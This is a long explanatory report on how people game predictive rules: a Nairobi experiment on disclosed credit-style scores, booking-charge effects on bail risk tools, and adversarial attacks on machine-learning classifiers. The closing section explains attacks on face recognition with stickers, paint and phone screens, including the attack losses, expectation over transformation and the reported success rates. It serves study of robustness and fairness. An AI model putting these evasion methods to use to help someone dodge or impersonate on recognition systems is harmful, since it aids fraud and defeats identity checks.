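The researchers then built two rules for each trait. They fitted the ordinary rule to behaviour in the control weeks using LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For the robust rule, they used the cost estimates to predict how each person would behave once the rule was in force, and looked for the weights that would give the smallest error on that predicted behaviour. Each rule could use at most three behaviours, so that participants could read it on a small screen.

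The rules for income show the difference:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule (cents per action) | Robust rule (cents per action) | Estimated cost k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to fake, and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters.

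Some participants saw only the trait and the reward. Others also saw the formula in plain words, along with a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a rule paid someone and what it would have paid had it known her true trait. Pooled over all the traits, the errors in dollars were:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
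|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gamed | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Expected if everyone knew the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. A lender deciding whether to publish its rule would compare the disclosed robust rule with the hidden ordinary one, and the robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher. When both rules were disclosed, the robust one was 11% more accurate. In the 2020 version, which pooled only three traits, the corresponding increases in error were similar, at 23% and 8%.

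The cost model predicted the robust rule's error much more accurately than the ordinary rule's. It implied that disclosure would roughly double the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, but the measured error was $4.64. Gaming did much less harm to the ordinary rule than the model predicted, perhaps because few people worked out the best response or bothered to carry it out. A lender that relied on the model alone would have greatly overestimated its losses from publishing the rule.

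The choice of traits also favours the robust rule. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say that they preferred traits for which the two rules differed clearly, a criterion missing from their registered plan. They acknowledge that such traits tend to be more sensitive to manipulation than a random selection would be. The study also lost all of one week's data to a server failure, and a formatting error spoiled one trait, age. These problems seem less serious than the selection of traits, since the robust rule still did better when the researchers put back the weeks with upload problems.

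The evidence for income alone is weak. The disclosed rules had errors of $3.68 and $3.48, each with a standard error of about $0.20 and based on fewer than 100 weekly observations. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so by a rough calculation, paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.60. The ordinary rule, once disclosed, therefore probably predicted income no better than a flat payment.

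Participants also had very little to gain by gaming the income rule. At the estimated costs, the best response for an average participant was to send 11 fewer texts and make one more call, which would have added about five cents to a payment of over three dollars. A lender whose data predict repayment well would put larger weights on them, so its customers would have a stronger reason to game. The experiment may therefore understate the problem for a good credit model, even though its participants had encouragement that real borrowers lack.

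### What secrecy achieves

People who didn't know the formula often changed their behavior in the wrong direction. When the app offered money for behaving like a high earner, the formula rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Participants who weren't shown it made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in control weeks, while those who saw it made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the same pattern holds across all the traits. When the formula was hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed.

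Random effort would have gone in the right direction about half the time. Under the hidden rules, 21% of the estimated changes were significantly in the wrong direction, so participants seem to have shared some mistaken ideas about, for example, how rich people use their phones. Secrecy protected the ordinary rule, whose error rose only from an expected $3.66 to $3.78, but it also led some participants to put effort into changes that lowered their pay.

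Secrecy gives less protection against a patient applicant. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report of a man who studied a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of use. He worked out the scoring method, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. None of the Nairobi participants had months to experiment on a single hidden rule.

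Lenders usually combine secrecy with retraining, which means fitting the model again on recent data once it starts to fail. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours. The most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining shifted the weight to other behaviours, people adjusted to the new rule, and the next retraining shifted the weight back. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still alternating between two inaccurate versions, while the robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

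The researchers chose those settings to show how bad the results can get. In the 2020 version, which used somewhat different settings, they also tried retraining on data from every past round instead of only the latest. The error fell from about 4,000 to 8 after two retrainings, compared with 2 for the robust rule. A lender that keeps its old data may avoid the worst of the cycle, but it still has to bear the losses from the first two rounds.

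The robust method is hard to use in practice because few lenders can pay customers to manipulate their behavior for several months. Surveys might be a cheaper way to estimate the costs of manipulation. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers in the United States, how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. In the appendix, an income rule built from surveyed costs has a predicted error of $3.64 under disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for the rule built from measured costs. If these predictions are right, surveys would provide most of the benefit for very little money. But the predictions come from the same cost model that was far off for the ordinary rule, and nobody has tested the survey-based rule on participants.

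### Objections to the perfectly rational applicant

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the misdirected effort in Nairobi as evidence against the standard theory, in which every applicant knows the rule and responds perfectly. They argue that people often respond imperfectly even to a rule they can read.

In the theory, applicants either move exactly to the cut-off or don't move at all, so scores should pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American FICO credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. The distribution was smooth, with no pile-up or gap.

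The smooth distribution shows that borrowers could not land precisely on 620, but they may still have been trying, because a borrower who pays down a card can't tell exactly how many points she will gain. Different lenders also used different cut-offs and looked at other information, as the paper acknowledges. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did pile up just above the pass mark, because teachers marking the papers lifted students over it. The pile disappeared after the state reformed the marking in 2012. The standard theory seems to fit people who know the rule and write down the number themselves, which describes a police officer entering a charge better than it describes most borrowers.

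Another objection concerns the theory's advice to lenders. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, across a broad class of assumptions about how applicants behave, the standard one leads to the rule with the highest social burden. A lender that expects perfect gaming from everyone sets its cut-off as high as the example's 0.5, so creditworthy applicants face a cut-off raised to counter gaming that mostly never happens. Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that if even a small random share of applicants doesn't respond at all, there may be no rule that best fits the data it produces. Retraining would then never settle on a rule, so theoretical results about where it settles depend on the assumption that every applicant responds, which is certainly false of real borrowers.

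They propose instead that each applicant responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. In the example, C might believe that the cut-off is 0.4, spend $300 to reach it and still be refused because the real cut-off is 0.5. Such errors spread out the applicants who would otherwise cluster at the cut-off. In their simulations, the lender's best cut-off falls as the errors grow. This describes the Nairobi data more plausibly, but it assumes that people's errors average out to zero, and the participants who faced hidden rules were wrong in the same direction too often for that to hold.

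### False answers outside the experiment

Participants in Nairobi changed what they did, and the app recorded it correctly. A loan applicant can also give a false answer. The best-measured cases that Björkegren and colleagues collect come from welfare programmes, where people gain by looking poorer. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a later survey, people who had faced the question under-reported owning one by 16%. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided who qualified for benefits, manipulation amounted to an estimated 7% of the national health and social security budget (Camacho and Conover, 2011).

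Both cases suggest that people give false answers once they know, or can guess, that an answer counts. The percentages don't carry over to income on a loan form, because a lender can ask for a payslip, a false one may lead to prosecution, and the borrower has to repay the loan. The Colombian case is still relevant because the disclosure to officials set off the manipulation. Brokers fill in loan applications for many customers, so a broker who learns a lender's formula can use it repeatedly, while an ordinary borrower might use it once.

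### When robustness makes it harder to qualify

Disclosing the rule lets a refused applicant work out what she would have to change to be approved, a benefit that the error figures leave out. Researchers call such a change recourse. Lenders that have to give reasons for a refusal already reveal part of what the applicant would need to change. If a lender tells her that her credit use is too high, she knows to lower it, but she could also use that information to fake a lower figure.

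A model is robust if a small change to its input doesn't flip its decision, and recourse is the smallest change that does. The refused applicant from the invented scorecard needed to earn about $5,000 more to reach the cut-off of 0. Suppose the lender fears that applicants may shift each feature by up to 0.1 in their favour. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3.0, so such shifts could raise a score by up to 0.30, and the lender raises the cut-off to 0.30 to compensate. If the applicant reports honestly, she now has to earn $12,500 more to reach it.

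Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured how adversarial training affects recourse, using data on 1,000 German credit applicants, the incomes of 48,842 adults, and 18,876 American defendants released on bail. For each dataset they trained ordinary models and adversarially trained robust ones, with perturbation budgets from 0.02 to 0.30. They then used several standard programs to search for recourse for the people in the test data. They recorded its cost, meaning the distance between a person's file and the suggested one, and its validity, meaning the share of searches whose suggestion changed the decision.

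Recourse always required larger changes from applicants under the attack-trained models, and the difference grew with the attack budget. Validity also fell, averaging zero for budgets above 0.2. Deeper or wider networks showed the same pattern.

A validity of zero partly reflects the limited time the programs had to search. Some people may have had a route to approval that was too far away to find. A model trained against very large changes may also give almost everyone the same answer, which would make it useless to the lender too. The paper's theorems about cost limit how far the two kinds of model can differ, but they don't prove that the robust one leads to higher costs. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

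Distance is a poor measure of how difficult either recourse or an attack is. The datasets include age and other facts that nobody can change. When a model has been trained to resist attacks, a real rise in income is no more likely to change the decision than an invented one.

For that reason, the conflict looks less severe when a lender defends itself by making false changes harder to make. If the lender confirms salaries with employers and leaves the cut-off at 0, the scorecard applicant still qualifies with a real pay rise of $5,000. The robust rule in Nairobi falls in between. It kept most of the reward for making calls, but it cut the reward for sending ten fewer daytime texts from about four cents to one, even for someone who had sincerely given up texting.

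Recourse can be unreliable. Krishna and colleagues cite several studies in which a small change to a person's file, or to the model, made earlier advice invalid. In one of these, from 2021, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could exploit this weakness by training a model so that a search starting from a person's true file leads to a difficult change, while a search starting from a slightly altered file leads to a much easier one. The lender could then alter the files of only the customers it favours. An auditor who compared the advice given on unaltered files would find the suggested changes similarly difficult for everyone.

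## What bail records show about changed inputs

Participants in the Nairobi experiment could change their inputs by sending more texts or making more calls, but a defendant awaiting a bail decision can change almost nothing that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) measures, because his age, convictions and missed hearings are already on record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) also bars staff from using anything the defendant tells them in an interview. One of the nine factors, whether the current offence is violent, depends on a police officer's choice on the day of the arrest.

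Staff score that factor from the booking charge, the offence for which the police hand a person over to the jail. Each jurisdiction keeps a list of violent offences, broadly those that involve injuring someone by force or trying to. If any charge from the arrest is on the list, the answer is yes, even when that charge is a misdemeanour and the main charge is a non-violent felony. Under the manual, staff should update the answer if a prosecutor later changes the charge.

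Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. Software prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it gives an incorrect charge the same two points as a correct one. A more useful requirement here is that every report to the judge must list the person's result on each of the nine factors, so a defence lawyer can at least see which entries to question.

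### One extra charge

In an invented example, police arrest a 25-year-old man for theft. He has an earlier charge still pending and one past misdemeanour conviction. In his score for failure to appear, each adds one point, and the total of 2 converts to 3 on the six-point scale. In his score for a new arrest, the pending charge adds three points and the conviction adds one, and the total of 4 also converts to 3. He has two points for a new violent arrest, and the violence flag needs four.

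Suppose he pushed a security guard on his way out of the shop, and the officer adds an assault charge that is on the local list. The first two scores don't depend on the current charge, so they stay at 3. The third total rises to 4, and the report shows a violence flag.

The effect on his recommendation depends on the local table. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) applies statewide, and Arizona Courts' *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) is an older example.

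| Local table | Theft only | Theft and assault |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Courts | Release with one phone call a month | No release recommended |
| Arizona Courts | Release on the lightest of three sets of conditions | Maximum conditions if released |
| City of New Orleans | Level 2, with a monthly phone call and one initial meeting | Level 3, with a monthly phone call and a monthly meeting |

The New Jersey result assumes that the theft is an indictable offence, the state's term for its more serious crimes. If neither charge were indictable or related to domestic violence, the final step would produce a milder recommendation of release with a phone call and a meeting every other week. Even so, the same formula and the same change lead to an extra meeting a month in one place and a recommendation of jail in another.

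The assault charge would not have produced a flag for a man of 25 with a clean record, because he would have had only two points. Among people over 20, the charge changes the result for those whose records already give them two or three points, such as from one past violent conviction, or from a pending charge and a conviction of any kind. A pending charge is also an accusation that no court has decided. Without the pending charge, the invented defendant would have had three points and no flag, even with the assault charge.

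Charges can also bypass the scores. In New Jersey, a carjacking charge leads to a recommendation against release, whatever the person's record. Tables for other instruments contain similar rules. In the table California Courts (2024) published for the ORAS-PAT, a pretrial tool from Ohio, a robbery or arson charge may raise the supervision level by one step.

### The San Francisco pilot

In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) used court records to measure how often such charges alter real recommendations in San Francisco. The city had adopted the PSA in May 2016, according to Skog and Lacoe (2021) in *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*.

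Police officers there had wide discretion over booking charges and, as Lum and colleagues describe it, almost no oversight. An officer who found one illegal gun could book the person for three. The district attorney's office was supposed to remove inflated charges, but it usually took about 48 hours to decide what to file. The PSA report was due within 24 hours because it was meant to get low-risk people out of jail quickly. The recommendation therefore reached the court before anyone had reviewed the charges it was based on.

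San Francisco's table had four levels, from release with court reminders to "Release Not Recommended". The two scaled scores determined the starting level. A charge on one list, which included murder, robbery and felony domestic violence, moved the case to the highest level, as did any violent charge combined with a violence flag. A charge on a second list, which included arson and misdemeanour stalking, raised the starting level by one. A violence flag without a violent charge also raised it by one.

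The city's public defender had scanned images of 2,450 assessments of its clients from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The researchers typed them into a spreadsheet and matched them to court records showing the outcome of each charge. Removing incomplete, duplicate and unmatched files left 1,916. They then wrote code that applied the city's rules and reproduced 97.4% of the final recommendations on the original forms. Most of the mismatches came from one cell of the table, where staff had to make a further judgment.

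About 88% of the cases had ended. The researchers ran the code twice on each of these, first with all the booking charges and then with only those that ended in a conviction.

| | All booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Sent straight to the top level | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Raised by one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation, from 1 to 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

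In 27.4% of cases, or about 460 people, the recommendation was stricter with all the booking charges than with the conviction charges alone. The violence flag appeared only because of unproven charges in 10.9% of cases, so it explains less than half of these increases. The researchers held the two scaled scores constant, so the remaining increases, in at least 16.5% of cases, must have come from the city's own rules about charges. Most of the sensitivity was therefore due to a policy that local officials wrote, and a more robust statistical formula would not have removed it.

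The results by race also depended on the table. Unproven charges sent 24.5% of Black defendants directly to the top level, compared with 18.1% of others, but the final recommendation rose for almost the same share of each group, 27.2% of Black defendants and 27.5% of others. Black defendants more often started at one of the two highest levels, where an unproven charge had less room to raise the recommendation. Lum and colleagues warn that a city that made its table more lenient could expose a racial gap that San Francisco's table hid.

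### What a dropped charge proves

The 27% figure measures how sensitive the recommendations were to the charges officials entered, not manipulation. A dropped charge doesn't prove that the officer meant to raise a score, or even that the charge was wrong. Prosecutors can drop a charge because a witness withdraws or because the defendant pleads guilty to another charge. An arrest also requires much weaker evidence than a conviction, so there would be some gap between booked charges and convictions even if every officer booked every suspect honestly.

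The comparison also differs from an attack in how much it changes the input. Researchers who attack a model usually look for a small change that flips its decision, whereas the second run removed every charge that had failed. An officer who wanted to raise a recommendation would need to add only one charge from the right list.

Using convictions as the standard can overstate or understate how much charges were inflated. Some defendants pleaded guilty in a different case as part of a joint deal, and the second run treated them as if none of their charges had held up. Leaving them out gave lower figures, though the researchers report the same overall pattern. But plea negotiations often start from the booking charge, and several studies that the paper cites found that people held in jail plead guilty to charges they would otherwise have beaten. An inflated charge could therefore lead to detention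 and then a guilty plea, and the resulting conviction would make the charge look justified.

The study probably also misses the effect of pending charges from earlier arrests, which it did not remove because it kept the scaled scores fixed. One pending charge adds three points to the total for a new arrest. If a court later dismissed that charge, those points had also raised the recommendation without a conviction.

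One of the researchers, Chesa Boudin, had a professional stake in the subject. The paper lists him at the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which supplied the files and represented the people in them. The other two worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit. By the time it announced the paper in January 2020, Boudin was the city's newly elected district attorney (HRDAG, 2020), running the office that reviews booking charges. The close match between the code and the original forms gives some reassurance about the calculation, but the sample covers only the public defender's clients.

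Detecting intent would require different data. Lum and colleagues suggest tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, over time and by the race of the person arrested, and checking whether particular officers repeatedly book people on charges that fail. Comparing bookings before and after the city adopted the PSA would reveal more. If officers booked with the score in mind, charges on the two lists should have become more common after adoption, relative to similar charges not on the lists. The pilot files don't allow this comparison because they begin after the PSA was adopted.

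Officials elsewhere knew the scores and cared about them. In *Directive 2016-6 v2.0*, the New Jersey Attorney General told prosecutors to presume in favour of a complaint-warrant, which keeps the defendant in jail until the release decision, if either scaled score was 3 or more. The original threshold was 4, so the presumption would have covered the invented defendant, with two scores of 3, only after the revision. In April 2017 the New Jersey Attorney General (2017) also asked the courts to modify the PSA and the state's table, after collecting comments from police and prosecutors. Openly requesting a policy change is very different from inflating a charge, but the request shows that the people who write the charges pay attention to how the formula uses them.

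Police may also have reasons to make offences look lighter. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) cites research on officers who respond to performance targets for crime by downgrading incidents or recording several as one. A pretrial score based on those records could therefore be too low.

### Answers on a questionnaire

Some instruments do use the defendant's own answers. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to predict reoffending, covers substance use, family, work, education and living situation as well as criminal history. Its maker does not disclose the specific factors, according to the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank that compared it with the PSA and other tools.

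Vague questions let both the person answering and the person filling in the form skew the result. Greene and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania questionnaire that asked parolees whether they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem, yes or no, without defining "problem". Someone who drank heavily for a year in his twenties could honestly give either answer, and he would have a strong reason to choose the one that lowers his score.

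COMPAS includes a "data validity check" to flag people suspected of "lying, sabotage, or incoherent responses". Such a check can catch answers that contradict each other, but is less likely to catch a consistent lie or an interviewer's mistake on an otherwise sensible form. Greene and colleagues recommend that designers regularly test their tools for gaming and, if they find it, update the algorithm more often or add some randomness. Randomness would make a score harder to game, but two people with identical records could get different ratings, which a court would struggle to defend.

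Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, was refused parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. Wexler's *Code of Silence* reports that the prison employee who ran the assessment had ticked "yes" on one question when the correct answer was "no". COMPAS's maker treats its weights as a trade secret, so Rodríguez could not recalculate the score. He compared his results with those of other prisoners and found one man whose answers matched his except on question 19.

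Rodríguez ran a black-box test by hand, changing one input while keeping the others fixed, and became convinced that this input mattered a great deal. A further article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that he returned to the parole board with the same faulty score and could not explain the error's effect without knowing the weights. Because the PSA's weights are published, a lawyer for the invented defendant could quickly show that one charge had added two points and triggered the flag, but an officer could also use them to decide which charge to add.

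Nothing suggests that the employee acted deliberately. The case also concerned parole rather than bail, so a board was deciding whether to release someone already serving a sentence. A correct score might not have freed him. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, found that New York's commissioners refused parole to some people with low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the sampled interviews, the board based its refusal at least partly on the original crime, which a corrected answer could not change.

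### Whether the judge follows the score

A changed recommendation harms a defendant only if it changes the judge's order. Lum and colleagues had no data on the orders, so they could not tell how many of the 460 or so people spent longer in jail or reported to an officer more often. If judges followed half of the raised recommendations, and would otherwise have followed the lower ones, unproven charges would have changed the outcome in about 14% of cases.

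The true share could be lower, because the judge also sees the charge and may impose strict conditions on someone charged with robbery, with or without the PSA. It could also be higher, because the report shows the violence flag separately, and a flag might worry a judge even when the final recommendation stays the same. Lum and colleagues add that when a charge has raised the recommendation, a judge may mistake a local policy about certain offences for a statistical finding about the defendant.

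Research on other tools shows that judges vary greatly in how closely they follow them. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing instrument that the state introduced in 2020. They overwhelmingly ignored it, and the state's own early analysis found no effect on sentences. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk, but she expects that those who did knew more about such tools than most, which would make their neglect of this one more striking. After years of public criticism, the commission in charge had reduced the display to a small box that either suggested getting more information about the defendant or read "NA". A false input could have changed little except the text in that box.

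In a Kentucky bail study that Pruss summarises, judges with a pretrial tool overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the tool did not increase releases overall. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but they also departed from the tool in ways that spared young people longer sentences. So judges who depart from a tool may correct a bad input, or they may add a new unfairness. None of these studies reports how often judges depart from the PSA, so the assumption that San Francisco's judges followed half of the raised recommendations is a guess.

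### Instruments in use and attacks by computer

The PSA is still in use. More than 40 jurisdictions had adopted it by the time of the San Francisco study, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research maps the places that use it now. The online *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores and applies each jurisdiction's own table. Recent local documents include a 2024 bench card for judges from the City of New Orleans and New Jersey's table of November 2024. Prisons in Catalonia have used a different instrument, RisCanvi, since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes its 43 features, 23 of which can change during a sentence, so staff have far more entries to get wrong or deliberately skew than with the PSA.

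Since the pilot, charge lists have become optional guidance for jurisdictions that use the PSA. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* advises that the local table should never include detention, but New Jersey's table still does, and several charges still lead straight to detention. California requires counties to check every three years that their tools predict accurately. Skog and Lacoe's study for San Francisco examined how well the PSA's scores predicted missed hearings and new arrests. Such a check may detect a badly fitted formula, but it would not test the charge rules that caused most of the changes in the pilot, because those rules were not predictions.

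Neither Lum and colleagues nor Greene and colleagues describe a computed attack, like those researchers ran on loan models, against a tool that a court was using. Such an attack on the PSA would be pointless because an officer can control only the present charges, and the published tables already show what each one does. Gradients and automated searches would help only against a tool with many inputs and hidden weights, and the attacker would also need a way to submit hundreds of trial cases.

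Computer scientists attack models of reoffending in the laboratory, often with what they call the COMPAS dataset. These are Florida court records that the news organisation ProPublica published with its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. They include COMPAS scores but not the software or its weights, so researchers who use them train a new model and attack that. Krishna and colleagues likewise measured recourse on their own bail model. Such results may reveal something about a type of model, but they don't show that anyone can manipulate COMPAS. The attacks may not even be possible in practice, because a model trained on these records relies heavily on the number of past offences, which a defendant could lower only by altering court records.

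## Laboratory attacks on face recognition with objects and light

Anyone can change how their face looks to a camera, whereas a defendant cannot edit the court record used at a bail hearing. For ten years, researchers have designed glasses, stickers, make-up and patterns of light that make face recognition models produce wrong results. All of these attacks change the scene in front of the camera. Attackers who can feed false images straight into the software, as in some deepfake fraud, don't have to deal with printing or lighting.

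### The attacker's objective

Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, write dodging and impersonation as losses based on the cosine similarity of two templates. If x′ is the attacker's altered face and a is a stored photograph of him, the aim in dodging is to:

minimise (1 + cos(f(x′), f(a))) / 2

In impersonation, b is a photograph of the target and the aim is to:

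minimise (1 − cos(f(x′), f(b))) / 2

Here f is the model that computes the template. Both losses run from 0 to 1. If a sticker lowers the wearer's similarity to his own photograph from 0.9 to 0.3, the dodging loss falls from 0.95 to 0.65. At a threshold of 0.35, a similarity of 0.3 is too low for a match, so the dodge succeeds. An impersonation with the same similarity to the target's photograph would fail.

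As with loan models, an attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient, this time to find which colours in the pattern change the similarity fastest. The feasible set is quite different, though, because he controls only the part of the picture that his object covers. Wang and colleagues write the altered image as:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

The mask M is 1 where the object covers the face and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on the object. The attacker can change the colours inside the mask by any amount, because an object such as a pair of glasses doesn't have to be invisible. The practical limits are the object's size and how odd it looks.

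### Surviving the camera

A pattern that works on a computer loses information when the attacker prints it and again when a camera photographs it. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and paper bends when someone wears it. The wearer may also turn his head, smile, or walk into the shade, so a pattern tuned to a single photograph may not work in the next one.

The usual remedy is called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many versions of the scene and looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss:

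minimise (1/n) · Σ loss(tᵢ(x, p))

Each tᵢ is a random combination of changes, such as a slight turn of the head, a shift in the object's position and a different brightness. The effect is easy to see with invented similarities for someone trying to dodge a system whose threshold is 0.35:

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Head turned | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to one photograph | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
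| Tuned to the average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The first pattern does far better than the second from the front but fails in the other two conditions. The second never does very well, but it stays below the threshold in all three.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much it helps to design forehead stickers to allow for changes of light and facial expression. They made two kinds of sticker for three volunteers, one with this allowance and one without. Under three levels of light, the wearers' average similarity to their own photographs was about 0.39 with the allowance and 0.47 without it.

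A patch's average performance in simulation doesn't show how often it will work in practice. *AdvScene* (2026), which deals with printed patches in general and not with faces, points out that a patch is fixed once it is in place. Whether it works then depends on the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings, so researchers have to test it on real scenes.

### From eyeglass frames to stickers

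The best-known early attack, which Sharif and colleagues described in 2016, used printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as somebody else. But, as Zheng and colleagues explain, the models in that study had learned to recognise at most 143 people and chose among them. Current models compare templates and are trained on millions of images of tens of thousands of people. Komkov and Petiushko found in 2020 that the eyeglass method failed against ArcFace, a widely used open model of this newer kind. They then put a larger sticker on a hat, which did lower the wearer's similarity to his own photographs.

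Zheng and colleagues moved the sticker to the forehead and tested it on 10 people, with full knowledge of the ArcFace model they were attacking. The wearers' average similarity to their own photographs fell from 0.92 to 0.31. With the hat method, the same people's average similarity was 0.38.

Wang and colleagues found only 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition between 2016 and 2024, covering stickers, masks, make-up, infrared light and projectors. Few of the attacks had much relevance to commercial products. An exception is a 2023 method that uses a printed, textured three-dimensional surface worn on the face. According to Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, it got past four commercial services that check for a live face, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These figures count systems rather than attempts, so they don't show how often the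 method worked.

### Four recent tests

Researchers have since tried simpler materials. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, 2025) printed a grey forehead patch with one pattern meant to work for any wearer. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (*From Pixels to Reality*, 2026) displayed a pattern on a phone that the volunteer held near their mouth. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (*Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026) painted stripes and chevrons on people's faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (*Ghost Attack*, 2026) used an old theatre illusion in which a reflection of one face appears over another.

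| Attack | Tested on | Systems | What the attacker knew | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead patch | 10 people on video | 2 open models | Similarity scores from ArcFace, nothing about FaceNet | Wrong identity in 63–72% of frames on ArcFace and 92–99% on FaceNet |
| Phone screen | 5 people, 125 attempts per method | A commercial camera, the online service Face++ and 1 open model | Nothing about the camera | Camera failed to recognise the person in 48–56% of attempts |
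| Face paint | 20 people, 1,120 photographs | 10 open models | Full details of the model used to design each pattern | Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
| Reflection | 100 faces displayed on a laptop | 5 open models, plus 7 detectors of false faces | Nothing | Reflected person matched in 0.5–9.3% of frames |

Only the phone test included a commercial product. Leonenkova and colleagues designed their patterns on three open models and hoped they would also work on the camera's unknown model. Patterns from older attacks, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24 to 28% of attempts, so the new ones worked about twice as often. They also report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern left recognition intact, which suggests that the phone wasn't simply hiding too much of the face. The dodging failed about half the time, although the researchers describe it as reliable.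 The test had only five volunteers, so the figure could easily be quite different for another group.

The Face++ results are harder to interpret. The new patterns lowered similarity to 0.76 or 0.78, and the older ones to between 0.78 and 0.80. Leonenkova and colleagues give no success rate for Face++, and without the service's threshold, nobody can tell whether it would have rejected anyone.

The face paint study has the most useful controls. It measured accuracy as how often a model correctly decided whether photographs showed the same person. A random pattern lowered average accuracy to 94.9%, while the best pattern lowered it to 80.2%, so most of the best pattern's effect came from its design rather than the mere presence of paint. Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues had used ChatGPT's image generator to add the patterns to existing photographs, where the same pattern lowered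 accuracy to 26.2%. The simulation correctly predicted which pattern would work best on real faces but greatly overstated its effect. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which helps the recognition model, so the paint might work better against a poor street camera.

Tests of the forehead patch used one-minute videos of volunteers walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. The models compared each frame with a public collection of faces that also contained ten photographs of the volunteer. The table of video results has no row for the same people without the patch, so some of the errors behind the 92 to 99% on FaceNet may be ones the model would have made anyway.

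### Why impersonation is harder

To dodge recognition, an attacker can move his template in any direction as long as it ends up far enough from his enrolled one, whereas an impostor has to land near one particular template. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If templates had only three dimensions, the directions within 60 degrees of a given face would cover a quarter of a sphere, so someone dodging could aim anywhere in the three quarters outside his own region, while an impostor would have to reach the target's quarter. Real templates have hundreds of dimensions, which makes the target's region a vanishingly small share of all possible directions.

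The forehead stickers of Zheng and colleagues changed the face template more in dodging than in impersonation. When the similarity scores are converted into angles, the dodging stickers moved the average template from 23 to 72 degrees away from the wearer's own photograph. The impersonation stickers moved it only from 85 to 73 degrees away from the target's photograph, a rise in similarity from 0.09 to 0.30. The attackers had full knowledge of the model in both cases.

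Whether 0.30 is enough depends on the threshold, and at 0.35 it isn't. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) assumes a threshold of 0.15 in an illustration using the same type of model. At that threshold, the average impersonation sticker would succeed and the average dodging sticker would fail. An operator who raises the threshold to keep impostors out makes dodging easier. This may be why several of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' painted volunteers said they could not unlock their own phones. The researchers suspect that phone makers set a strict threshold because a false match is so serious, but they don't say how many volunteers tried.

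Of the four recent studies, only the reflection test attempted impersonation. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the most vulnerable model, ArcFace, accepted 32.8% of frames as someone other than the attacker. Most of these frames matched a person who was neither the attacker nor the target. ArcFace matched the reflected target in only 6.7% of frames, and the highest rate for any model was 9.3%.

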